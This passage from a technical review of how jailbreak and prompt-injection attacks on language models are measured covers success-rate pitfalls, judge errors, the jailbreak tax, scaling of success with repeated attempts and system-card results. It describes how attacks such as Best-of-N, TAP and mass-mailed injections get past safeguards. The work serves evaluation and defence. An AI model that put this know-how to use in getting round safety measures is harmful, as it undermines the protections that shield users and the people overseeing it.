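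Chouldechova and colleagues checked a comparison by Chu and colleagues of 17 jailbreak methods, in which each method got about 50 tries per request but the baseline, the plain request with no jailbreak, got only one. When they gave the plain requests 50 tries on Llama 2 7B with a very random sampling setting, the attack success rate reached 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88, and most had scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable. Llama 2 7B is also an old, small model, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. The criticism of the method still applies, because a jailbreak deserves credit only if it beats the plain request repeated the same number of times.

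Even the arrangement of the tries can change which attack ranks higher. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, another small open model. The first scored 32% with a single response per request, and the second scored 64% with five parallel searches of up to five rounds each. When the first attack was allowed five responses and the second was cut to one search of five rounds, the scores became 66% and 16%. Each version was run only once, on 50 requests, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain why the first attack went from 32 points behind to 50 points ahead.

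Most attacks also have their own settings, and papers tend to report the setting that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran nine variants of one attack on 100 requests to Mistral-7B. The best variant had an ASR of 69% and the average was 39.7%, while at least one variant succeeded on 88% of the requests. For 36 variants of a second attack, these figures were 81%, 15.9% and 100%. Maple and colleagues want papers to report all three numbers, which seems right, since they measure different things. They interpret the gap between the best variant's ASR and the share of requests on which any variant succeeded as a sign that variants succeed on different requests. Some of the gap may come from repeated attempts, though, because they did not run the best variant as many times as there were variants.

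### Errors made by the judge

Suppose now that two ASRs do estimate comparable quantities. The judge can still distort them. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Among n responses, αn are real successes, and the judge flags TPR·αn of them on average. The other (1 − α)n are failures, of which it flags FPR·(1 − α)n. Adding the two and dividing by n gives the expected rate:

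E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems, A and B, that are equally vulnerable, with α = 0.5. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet on average it gives A an ASR of 0.46 and B an ASR of 0.60. It must therefore catch 76% of real successes and wrongly flag 16% of failures on A, compared with 90% and 30% on B. More of its errors on B are false alarms, so a reader would conclude that B is less safe when only the judge's errors differ.

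Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for B. The correction works only if the testers have measured the judge's error rates on each system separately. Papers usually give an overall accuracy figure, which is not enough.

Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues that used two judges to score one attack on two Claude models. The attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge, which reverses the order. The same paper notes that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of answering safely that both judges often mistook for harmful help.

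*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used automated judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The best judge, JADES, breaks a request into sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each. On one set, which had 400 responses, it agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, with a false positive rate of 5.8%. This result may slightly overstate JADES's accuracy because the researchers who built it also built that set, but JADES also ranked first on the other set.

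Even an error rate of 5.8% is large when a system is well defended. Mu's figures imply that JADES detects about 90% of real successes. At those rates, a system with a true α of 1% would have an expected ASR of about 6.6%, and a system with an α of 0.1% would have about 5.9%. A tenfold difference in vulnerability changes the expected ASR by less than a percentage point, and the judge's errors keep it above 5.8%. The error rate may be somewhat lower in real tests, since well-defended systems produce many flat refusals, which are easy to recognise.

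A judge can also get the total roughly right while misclassifying many individual responses. On Mu's second set, which has 330 responses and no refusals, humans counted 73 successes, or 22%. The judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench would have reported an ASR of about 26%. More than a third of the successes it counted were false, and it missed a quarter of the real ones, so the errors nearly cancelled. They would not cancel on a stronger system with a true α of 2%, where the same error rates would lead the judge to report about 13%.

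Repeated attempts give a judge more chances to produce a false positive. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has about a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392 harmless responses. An attack that never worked could therefore get a best-of-392 score near 1. In a real case, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, at an ordinary level of randomness. Every request got at least one response without a refusal phrase, so keyword matching gave an ASR of 100%. A trained classifier gave 80% and a language-model judge 50%, and an informal reading by one of the researchers gave about 42%.

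### Requests that break no policy

The list of requests can be as misleading as the judge. Chu and colleagues built a list of 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of use that the big providers' policies restrict. Without any jailbreak, ASRs on this list ranged from 0.31 to 0.52 across models and reached 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, which is a simpler explanation for the high ASRs than the models being very unsafe. The harmless requests included a question about how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work and a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

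They checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the borderline requests asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write scripts for calling voters, without asking it to do so for any particular campaign. Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban. On requests like these, a high ASR may only show that a model is helpful, and a system that refused them would look more robust because it refused too much.

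Chouldechova and colleagues got a success rate of 0.83 by repeating plain requests, but they used the same 160 requests, so the rate probably overstates how often repetition yields anything harmful. This affects their comparison with the 17 jailbreaks less, because they tested the jailbreaks on the same list.

Other lists have different faults. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench ask for bomb-making instructions, so one weakness can count 24 times. Another list asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but gives no symptoms. Souly and colleagues assembled 313 requests in six categories and checked that current models refused every one. They also required that a person with internet access could write a good answer to each within an hour. This makes responses easy to check and safe to publish,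 but a high score does not show that a system gave an attacker anything hard to find elsewhere.

Attack success rates are also hard to compare across categories, because nobody has put the categories' difficulty on a common scale. If attacks succeed on 60% of fraud requests and 20% of hate speech requests, the fraud requests may have been milder. The comparison makes sense if testers draw both sets from real user requests, since the two rates then describe how the system behaves in ordinary use.

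### What should count as success

Many early studies counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. This method is easy to run and repeat, but it also counts nonsense as a success. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published ASR of 43% for a translation-based attack on GPT-4, they got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers.

Their alternative, StrongREJECT, uses a language model to rate each response. It first decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5 and rescales those ratings to run from 0 to 1. The score is

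(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing but empty answer.

To check the scoring, five people labeled 1,361 responses from four models attacked with 17 kinds of jailbreak. Scores and labels both ran from 0 to 1, and the median label was treated as the correct score. On average, keyword matching scored responses 0.484 too high and StrongREJECT 0.012 too high. Keyword matching's ranking of the jailbreaks correlated at −0.39 with the human ranking, so the methods it ranked higher tended to be the ones people ranked lower. StrongREJECT's ranking correlated at 0.85.

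Souly and colleagues then scored 37 jailbreaks on all 313 requests. On each of three models, the best single method averaged about 0.74, and most methods scored far lower. Picking the best method for each request would have raised the average to 0.95 or more. Both results matter for ranking systems, because most jailbreaks were much weaker than their inventors had reported, but the models were still easy to break for anyone willing to try many.

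The choice of criterion still reverses rankings in newer work. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small models. A translation attack ranked first under keyword matching (96.0%) and last under a judge that followed StrongREJECT's instructions (2.7%). Of 50 final responses they read, 31 had only translated the request back into English. But the StrongREJECT-style judge was not always the strictest. It gave another attack 37.3%, while a trained classifier gave it 0%. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for these responses, so their results can't establish which judge is right.

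A judge that rates how convincing an answer is can give wrong instructions a high score. Few people, and perhaps few models, know enough to tell whether a weapon design would work, so measuring usefulness properly requires questions with known answers.

### The jailbreak tax

Souly and colleagues suspected that keyword matching does so badly because jailbreaks make models less capable as well as more willing to answer. They first applied the 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so any fall in the score had to come from worse answers. They then applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions that GPT-4o had no reason to refuse. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers most.

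Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the effect with questions that have definite answers. They instructed or further trained models to refuse school mathematics or biology questions, then used eight jailbreaks to make them answer. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they could not retrain, they reworded mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, to trigger the model's own safeguards. To check that odd wording alone did not hurt performance, they reworded the problems again with unicorns and potions, and kept only those the model could still solve.

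If U₀ is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse and U is its accuracy on the questions it answers after a jailbreak, then

tax = (U₀ − U) / U₀.

Because U is calculated only from the answered questions, the tax is separate from the success rate. An attacker's chance of getting a correct answer is the success rate multiplied by U.

Across the experiments, the tax ranged from almost nothing to a 92% loss of accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of grade-school problems right, and one jailbreak cut that by 91%, to about 8%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attacks succeeded on over 99% of the reworded problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Cancelling the instruction to refuse restored full accuracy, so the loss came from the jailbreaks, not the refusal training. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between an attack's success rate and its tax, so an ASR based on non-refusal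 can't be used to measure usefulness.

They also found that larger models did not lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Newer evidence removes most of the comfort that result seemed to offer defenders. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a paper from Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five biology and science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, given the most time to reason, lost 7.7%. The strongest attack, which was automated, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%.

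Differences between the two studies probably explain their disagreement. Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, while Zhu and colleagues compared several generations of Claude. Many of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the request in a code, and stronger models were better at reading it. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would.

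Jailbreaks still reduce performance on difficult work. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that needs the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relies most on recall. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, some of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. All five benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, which an impaired model can sometimes answer correctly by guessing, so they may understate the loss in open-ended work. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on degraded answers when arguing that a system is safe, which is sound advice given how small the loss from the best attack was.

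### Whether a jailbreak works twice

An ASR usually counts a request as broken after one success. That is a suitable measure for an attacker who wants a single answer, but someone who needs help with fifty steps in a row needs a jailbreak that keeps working. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn that an attack may have a high ASR and still fail to reproduce consistently.

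Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, describe a jailbreak that worked on five of ten attempts, although the method behind it had a published ASR of 80%. They also ran four attacks on five open-weight models and had the judge assess each success ten times. Counting only the successes it rated harmful all ten times lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points. The most successful attack's ASR fell from 96% to 80%.

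Most of this drop reflects randomness in the judge's verdicts rather than unreliable jailbreaks. When Monteuuis and colleagues removed that randomness, the drop disappeared. If the models' answers had changed from one assessment to the next, a consistent judge should still have recorded some failures. Under the same ten-out-of-ten rule, another attack's ASR was 86% when the judge had no randomness and 32% when the judge was at its most random setting. The test set had only ten requests, so these percentages are rough. Removing the randomness also doesn't make the judge more accurate, since it may repeat the same mistake every time.

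Zhu and colleagues tested reuse more directly. They ran the strongest automated attack once against Anthropic's deployed classifiers and obtained 135 variants of a jailbreak, then picked one at random for each of 25 harmful biology requests. Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of the exchanges got past the classifier. So at least one kind of jailbreak can be reused reliably on new requests against deployed safeguards. Monteuuis and colleagues didn't test any provider's full system, so their results don't show how often an ordinary jailbreak would fail on a second try against one.

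### What a comparable report must state

A report should first explain where the requests came from, how the testers chose them, and why a full answer to each would breach a stated policy. It should also give the exact version and settings of the system and the conditions of the attack, including whether the attackers tuned the attack on the same system and requests. Nguyen and colleagues ask for the number of responses, the number of parallel searches, the stopping rule and any calls to other models, since attacks with equal numbers of responses can use very different amounts of computing. If the attack has variants, the report should state how many the testers tried and whether the headline figure is the best, the average or the total.

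An attack success rate (ASR) should appear alongside the rule for combining attempts and the baseline, which is the ASR of the plain requests with the same number of tries. The report should also define success, give any threshold, and identify the judge by version and level of randomness. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge against human labels separately for every system and every attack. Where possible, the judge should not be the model that guided the attack, because an attack can become tuned to that model's scoring.

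In a hypothetical report, testers applied a single fixed jailbreak, developed on another system, to 200 requests that breach the provider's policy. The judge found specific and correct help in 80 of the first-try answers, so the ASR is 40%, with a 95% interval of 33% to 47%. Without the jailbreak, the same requests succeeded 2% of the time. On a labelled sample of this system's answers, the judge caught 90% of real successes and wrongly flagged 5% of failures as successes, so the corrected estimate is about 41%. A second system's ASR would be comparable if the testers used the same requests, jailbreak and number of tries, and measured the judge's errors on that system too.

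Publishing the record of every attempt would let others recalculate the rate under a different rule or with a better judge. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the ASR ambiguously and leave its calculation out of their published code. The existing logs for their own case study were not detailed enough, so they had to rerun the experiments.

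## How success grows with repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try again after failing, so the success rate of a single attempt understates what a persistent attacker can do. The attack success rate at k attempts (ASR@k) is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Two systems with the same ASR@1 can have very different ASR@k when k is large.

Take one request, and suppose that each attempt on it succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

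1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 100. The chance passes 50% at 35 attempts. At first, doubling the attempts nearly doubles the chance of at least one success, because that chance is close to the number of attempts multiplied by the chance per attempt while the product is small.

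### Why the spread of p matters

A test covers many requests, each with its own p, and ASR@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all of them. The average p, which is ASR@1, is not enough to calculate ASR@k. The three hypothetical systems below all have an ASR@1 of 2%.

| How p varies across requests | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has p = 0.02 | 2% | 18% | 87% | 100% |
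| Half have p = 0.04, half have p = 0 | 2% | 17% | 49% | 50% |
| 2% have p = 1, the rest have p = 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Retrying raises an attacker's chance of success on every request in the first system but on none in the last, where a request that fails on the first attempt fails on all later ones. A one-shot test can't distinguish these systems.

Because 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, variation in p across requests can only lower ASR@k for a given ASR@1. Assuming every request has the same p therefore gives the highest possible ASR@k, as long as the attempts are independent.

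Real systems fall in between. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides an instruction in content that an AI agent reads during a task, such as an email. The attacker is an outsider rather than the user, so the threat model differs from that of a jailbreak, but the same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had p = 0.047, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. That prediction is roughly right for ten attempts but far too high for 100, because by then most of the easy cases have already been broken.

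### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Testers can rarely run thousands of attempts on every request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an estimator, SABER, that extrapolates from a smaller test. SABER uses the number of successes on each request to estimate how p varies across requests, then uses that variation to calculate the expected success rate at larger k.

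It assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. (This α is different from the α used for success probability in the discussion of attack success rates.) The average p is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the distribution piles up near zero, meaning that many requests are very hard to break.

Testers first make n attempts on each request, say 100, and count the successes. They then find the α and β that make those counts most likely. This step allows for luck, so a request with no successes in 100 attempts does not automatically get p = 0. Finally, they average (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution to get the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts:

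1 − ASR@k = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + k) / Γ(α + β + k)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large k, the second bracket is close to k^(−α), which gives the scaling law

1 − ASR@k ≈ C·k^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β).

Only α appears in the exponent because the requests still unbroken after many attempts are those with p near zero, and α describes how common those requests are. Every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of unbroken requests by 10^(−α).

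The version that worked best in most cases avoids C by starting from the measured ASR@n:

1 − ASR@k ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/k)^α.

Suppose that 30% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4. Ten times as many attempts would multiply that share by about 0.4, leaving 12% unbroken and giving an ASR@1,000 of about 88%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench, using three attacks, two target models and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they ran 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true curve, then gave SABER only 100 of them. Its predictions of ASR@1,000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the 12 errors in the results table average 1.66, which matches the abstract.

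The simpler method puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k. It goes wrong on requests that did not break in the small test. A request with p = 0.002 has an 86% chance of breaking within 1,000 attempts, but it also has an 82% chance of not breaking in a test of 100 attempts. In that case its observed success rate is zero, and the method predicts that it will never break.

SABER needs little data. For one combination, ten attempts per request were enough to predict ASR@50 to within 0.25 points, while the simple method missed by almost 23. When the total number of attempts is limited, it is usually better to test more requests than to make more attempts on each. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

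On GPT-4.1-mini, the attack ADV-LLM succeeded more often than Best-of-N on the first attempt (about 27% to 15%, according to the fitted distributions), but Best-of-N overtook it by the 15th attempt. ADV-LLM's α was only 0.16, against 0.37 for Best-of-N. At 1,000 attempts, Best-of-N had succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%. One passage in the paper describes a small α as a sign of rapidly growing risk, but the paper's formula and results show the opposite.

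Solving the formula for the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate gives a simple measure of how hard a system is to break. Using data from 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that Best-of-N would need 466 attempts to break 95% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, and it needed 484. Their other two predictions were off by 12% and 19%.

### Requests that may never break

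SABER tends to underestimate how often attacks succeed, which makes a system look safer than it is. Its predictions were too low in nine of the 12 combinations, and the largest error was an estimate of 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. The Beta distribution also did not fit three of the 12 well, including the one with the largest error. Feng and colleagues suggest that in such cases, for too many requests, attacks succeed almost always or almost never.

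The basic model also implies that every request breaks eventually, because a Beta distribution gives no request a p of exactly zero. The paper offers an extended version in which a share π of requests never breaks, so ASR@k levels off at 1 − π instead of climbing to 100%. Estimating π is difficult because a request with p = 0.0001 has a 99% chance of surviving 100 attempts, so in a small test it looks just like an unbreakable one.

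The three figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much this can matter. Suppose 37% of the cases were unbreakable and the rest all had p = 0.075. The success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts would then be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as observed, and the rate at 1,000 attempts would still be 63%. A power law through the observed rates at 10 and 100 attempts instead predicts 79% at 1,000. The three figures don't rule out either forecast.

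This uncertainty is greatest for well-defended systems, where SABER's accuracy is unknown. In all 12 combinations, the attacker broke at least 72% of requests within 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues did not test the most expensive leading models because of the cost. Their true curves also come from automated judges, so SABER predicts how often a judge will report a success, including false alarms that build up over many attempts.

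### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A system that behaves well on 1,000 test prompts may receive billions in use, and a few of those may be far more effective than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict how well the most effective of those prompts would work.

The method starts from a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to that exact prompt contains the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that gets only refusals in a test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. Since the danger comes mostly from the highest probabilities, the method uses only the ten largest from the test.

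For each of the ten, the researchers calculate a score, ψ = −log(−log p), where p is the elicitation probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that at the high end, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line. The researchers fit this line and extend it. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, the line corresponds to

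−log Q(n) ≈ A·n^(−c),

where A and c are constants from the fit. Suppose that one prompt in 100 exceeds a probability of 10^(−5) and one in 1,000 exceeds 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk from 5 to 4, a factor of 0.8. Two more tenfold steps shrink it to 3.2 and then 2.56, so the method predicts that one prompt in 100,000 exceeds about 0.3%.

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a prompt produces a harmful answer) among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000.

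The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off. A method that fitted a standard bell-shaped distribution to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its estimates were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten largest scores.

The researchers also forecast how common dangerous prompts would be, counting a prompt as dangerous if its probability passed a set threshold. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the bell-shaped alternative. The alternative had underestimated the top probabilities only moderately, but a small error in those probabilities leads to a much larger error in the estimated number of rare prompts.

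A third forecast estimated the chance of getting at least one harmful answer when every prompt is tried once. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is very effective. With 500,000 prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of success, it is 39%. Forecasts made from 1,000 test prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

A smaller experiment came closer to a real jailbreak test. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and used keywords to check whether the answers contained useful information. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by only a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 orders of magnitude), and they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

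Developers could use these forecasts to learn that a failure is likely to appear after launch. The forecasts are less suitable for ranking systems, since an error of even one order of magnitude would hide most differences between systems. They also assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who do not adapt, and they acknowledge that real attackers may change their prompts in response to the model's behavior.

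### Comparing attacks at equal budgets

Papers on new attacks often give each attack a different number of tries, as in the comparison of 392 responses against one. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) retested 11 published attacks with the same limit of 100 calls to the target per request. Every answer from the target counted as a call, including refusals, each answer in a batch, and answers used only to prepare an attack. They measured calls rather than computing power because outsiders can count calls exactly, even for closed systems, and because providers limit and monitor them.

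On 200 HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the ranking of two attacks depended on the number of calls. After five calls, TAP, which uses another language model to write its prompts, had succeeded on 60.5% of requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N had succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. The early gap of 34 requests is too large to attribute to chance, but the later gap is only nine requests, so the evidence that Best-of-N overtakes TAP is weaker than the evidence that it catches up.

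He and colleagues also report the average number of target calls per request, counting 100 for any request that never broke. On this model, TAP averaged 16.2 calls and Best-of-N 27.4, so the attack with the lower final success rate was the quicker one. With a budget of B calls, the average is

(1 − ASR@0) + (1 − ASR@1) + … + (1 − ASR@(B − 1)), where ASR@0 = 0,

because each term is the share of requests that still need another call. It equals the area above the ASR curve, and therefore reflects the whole curve up to B. It is still a single number, though, and two curves that cross can have the same area.

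The ranking of the target models also depends on the attack. With 100 calls of Best-of-N, GPT-4o was the most robust of the five models tested, with an ASR of 54.5%. With 100 calls of TAP, its ASR was 85.0%, while OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models had ASRs of 58.0% and 22.5%. Giving every system the same number of attempts makes a comparison fairer, but the result may still hold only for the attack tested.

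A few attacks quickly ran out of new prompts to try. One consisted of eight fixed templates, and repeating a template would have achieved nothing because He and colleagues had switched off the randomness in the targets' answers. Its success rate stopped rising after eight calls, but by then it had succeeded on 95.5% of the requests on Llama 3.1 8B. Across all five models, it averaged 90.7% with eight calls, while Best-of-N averaged 81.3% with 100.

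The number of calls to the target model doesn't capture all the work an attack takes. The ReNeLLM attack succeeded on 98.7% of requests on average and needed only 3.9 target calls for each, but it also made many calls to its own attacking model. No attack that relied on such a model needed the fewest calls of both kinds at every level of success. The count also excludes the length of the prompts, the price of access and the time spent writing the templates. He and colleagues did not test attacks that take place over several turns of a conversation.

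### Success at several values of k in system cards

A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's cards now give prompt-injection results for different numbers of attempts. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan created with UK AISI, its American counterpart and several developers. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions, in which people attack AI agents. Gray Swan selected attacks that worked on many different models, and they cover 37 scenarios, such as stealing private data or making unwanted payments.

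| System | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The order is the same at all three budgets. The most robust model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Comparisons between developers are less reliable than those between Claude models, because Gray Swan tested Claude with its standard classifiers on and the other models through their public services, which may have had other protections.

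According to Anthropic, only five of 7,124 attack runs on Fable 5.1 succeeded, which gives a rate of 0.07% and a 95% interval of roughly 0.02% to 0.16%. At rates this low, ten attempts give about ten times the one-attempt figure regardless of how p varies between scenarios, so this curve is of little use for predicting the success rate after 1,000 attempts.

Attacks collected in advance also can't adjust to a new target. Anthropic's card therefore includes tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that makes 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trained a new, stronger version on the same scenarios. The table shows some of its results with and without probes (extra filters that inspect incoming content for hidden instructions).

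| System | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 with thinking, no probes | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5 with thinking, no probes | 86.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 without thinking, no probes | 40.3% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 with thinking, probes on | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |

The probes cut the per-attempt success rate against Opus 5 by four-fifths. Measuring only whether 200 attempts were enough hides this reduction because of the floor effect, and makes these four set-ups look equally weak.

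The results from the older, weaker version of Shade show that some scenarios were harder to break than others. It succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5 with thinking. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken nearly all 40 scenarios, but 13 were not broken. A browser test with 110 scenarios and ten attempts on each showed the same pattern. 29 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without extra safeguards. They would have broken about 26 scenarios if every attempt had carried the same risk, but they broke only ten.

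Some of the spread comes from routing between models. When a classifier detects possible cyber misuse, the system can send a Fable 5.1 request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 without probes went through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a break. The curve describes the whole system rather than Fable 5.1 alone, so a developer who wanted to lower it would have to start with the routing.

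The same model's success rate can also grow very differently in different settings. According to figures VentureBeat took from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, 200 attempts in a coding environment produced no successes. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios, so each scenario may account for about seven percentage points.

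Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Fable 5.1 results, describes Opus 5.5 as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card.

### Dependence, learning and account bans

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k requires attempts to be independent, and in practice they often aren't. If the model's sampling randomness is switched off, a repeated prompt gets the same answer every time, so 100 identical attempts amount to one. Attempts that are slight variations on one idea may also succeed or fail together. In these cases, the number of attempts overstates how thoroughly the testers searched.

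The curve itself shows whether later attempts do better or worse than earlier ones. Among requests that have survived k − 1 attempts, the share that break on the next one is

h(k) = [ASR@k − ASR@(k − 1)] / [1 − ASR@(k − 1)].

If all requests were alike and attempts were independent, h would stay constant. In SABER's model, it falls, because the easy requests break first and leave the hard ones behind:

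h(k) = α / (α + β + k − 1).

For Best-of-N on GPT-4.1-mini, this gives about 15% for the first attempt and 0.4% for the 101st.

An attacker who learns from failures pushes h back up. The two effects can cancel, so a constant h may mean that requests are equally hard and the attacker learns nothing, or that the remaining requests are harder and the attacker has improved. Testers can't tell these cases apart from the curve alone. They could try the same requests with an attack that doesn't learn, which would show how much of the change in h comes from the requests.

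Extrapolation can also fail completely when attackers learn. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke defences with adaptive attacks that used different methods from the defences' original tests, so no formula applied to those tests would have predicted the breaks. An estimate from SABER applies only to more attempts with the same attack.

ASR@k counts attempts separately for each request, which suits an attack that has to search again each time. But what an attacker learns on one request may help with the next. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker might need 500 attempts for the first request and one for each of the others, and an average over requests would not show this difference.

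Account bans work in the defender's favour. Suppose that the provider bans an account with probability d after each failed attempt. The chance that an attacker succeeds before losing the account is

p / [p + (1 − p)d].

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success (p = 0.02) and a 5% chance of triggering a ban (d = 0.05), an attacker has a 29% chance of succeeding before being banned. Without bans, unlimited attempts would eventually succeed. The same bans would hardly affect an attack with p = 0.5, which succeeds before a ban 95% of the time, so monitoring adds most to systems that are already hard to break.

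An attacker with ten accounts would still have a 97% chance of success in the first case, if the accounts were independent and nobody linked them. The protection from bans therefore depends on how much a new account costs and how well the provider can spot a returning attacker. If the provider agrees not to ban anyone during a test, the resulting ASR@k leaves out this protection. Open-weight models don't have it, because using them requires no account.

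In prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker doesn't need an account with the AI provider. As Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card points out, someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that read it had an independent 0.1% chance of obeying, the chance that at least one would obey would be about 63%. Anthropic also notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely, and that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they are targeting, whereas Shade can.

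### Ranking systems by their curves

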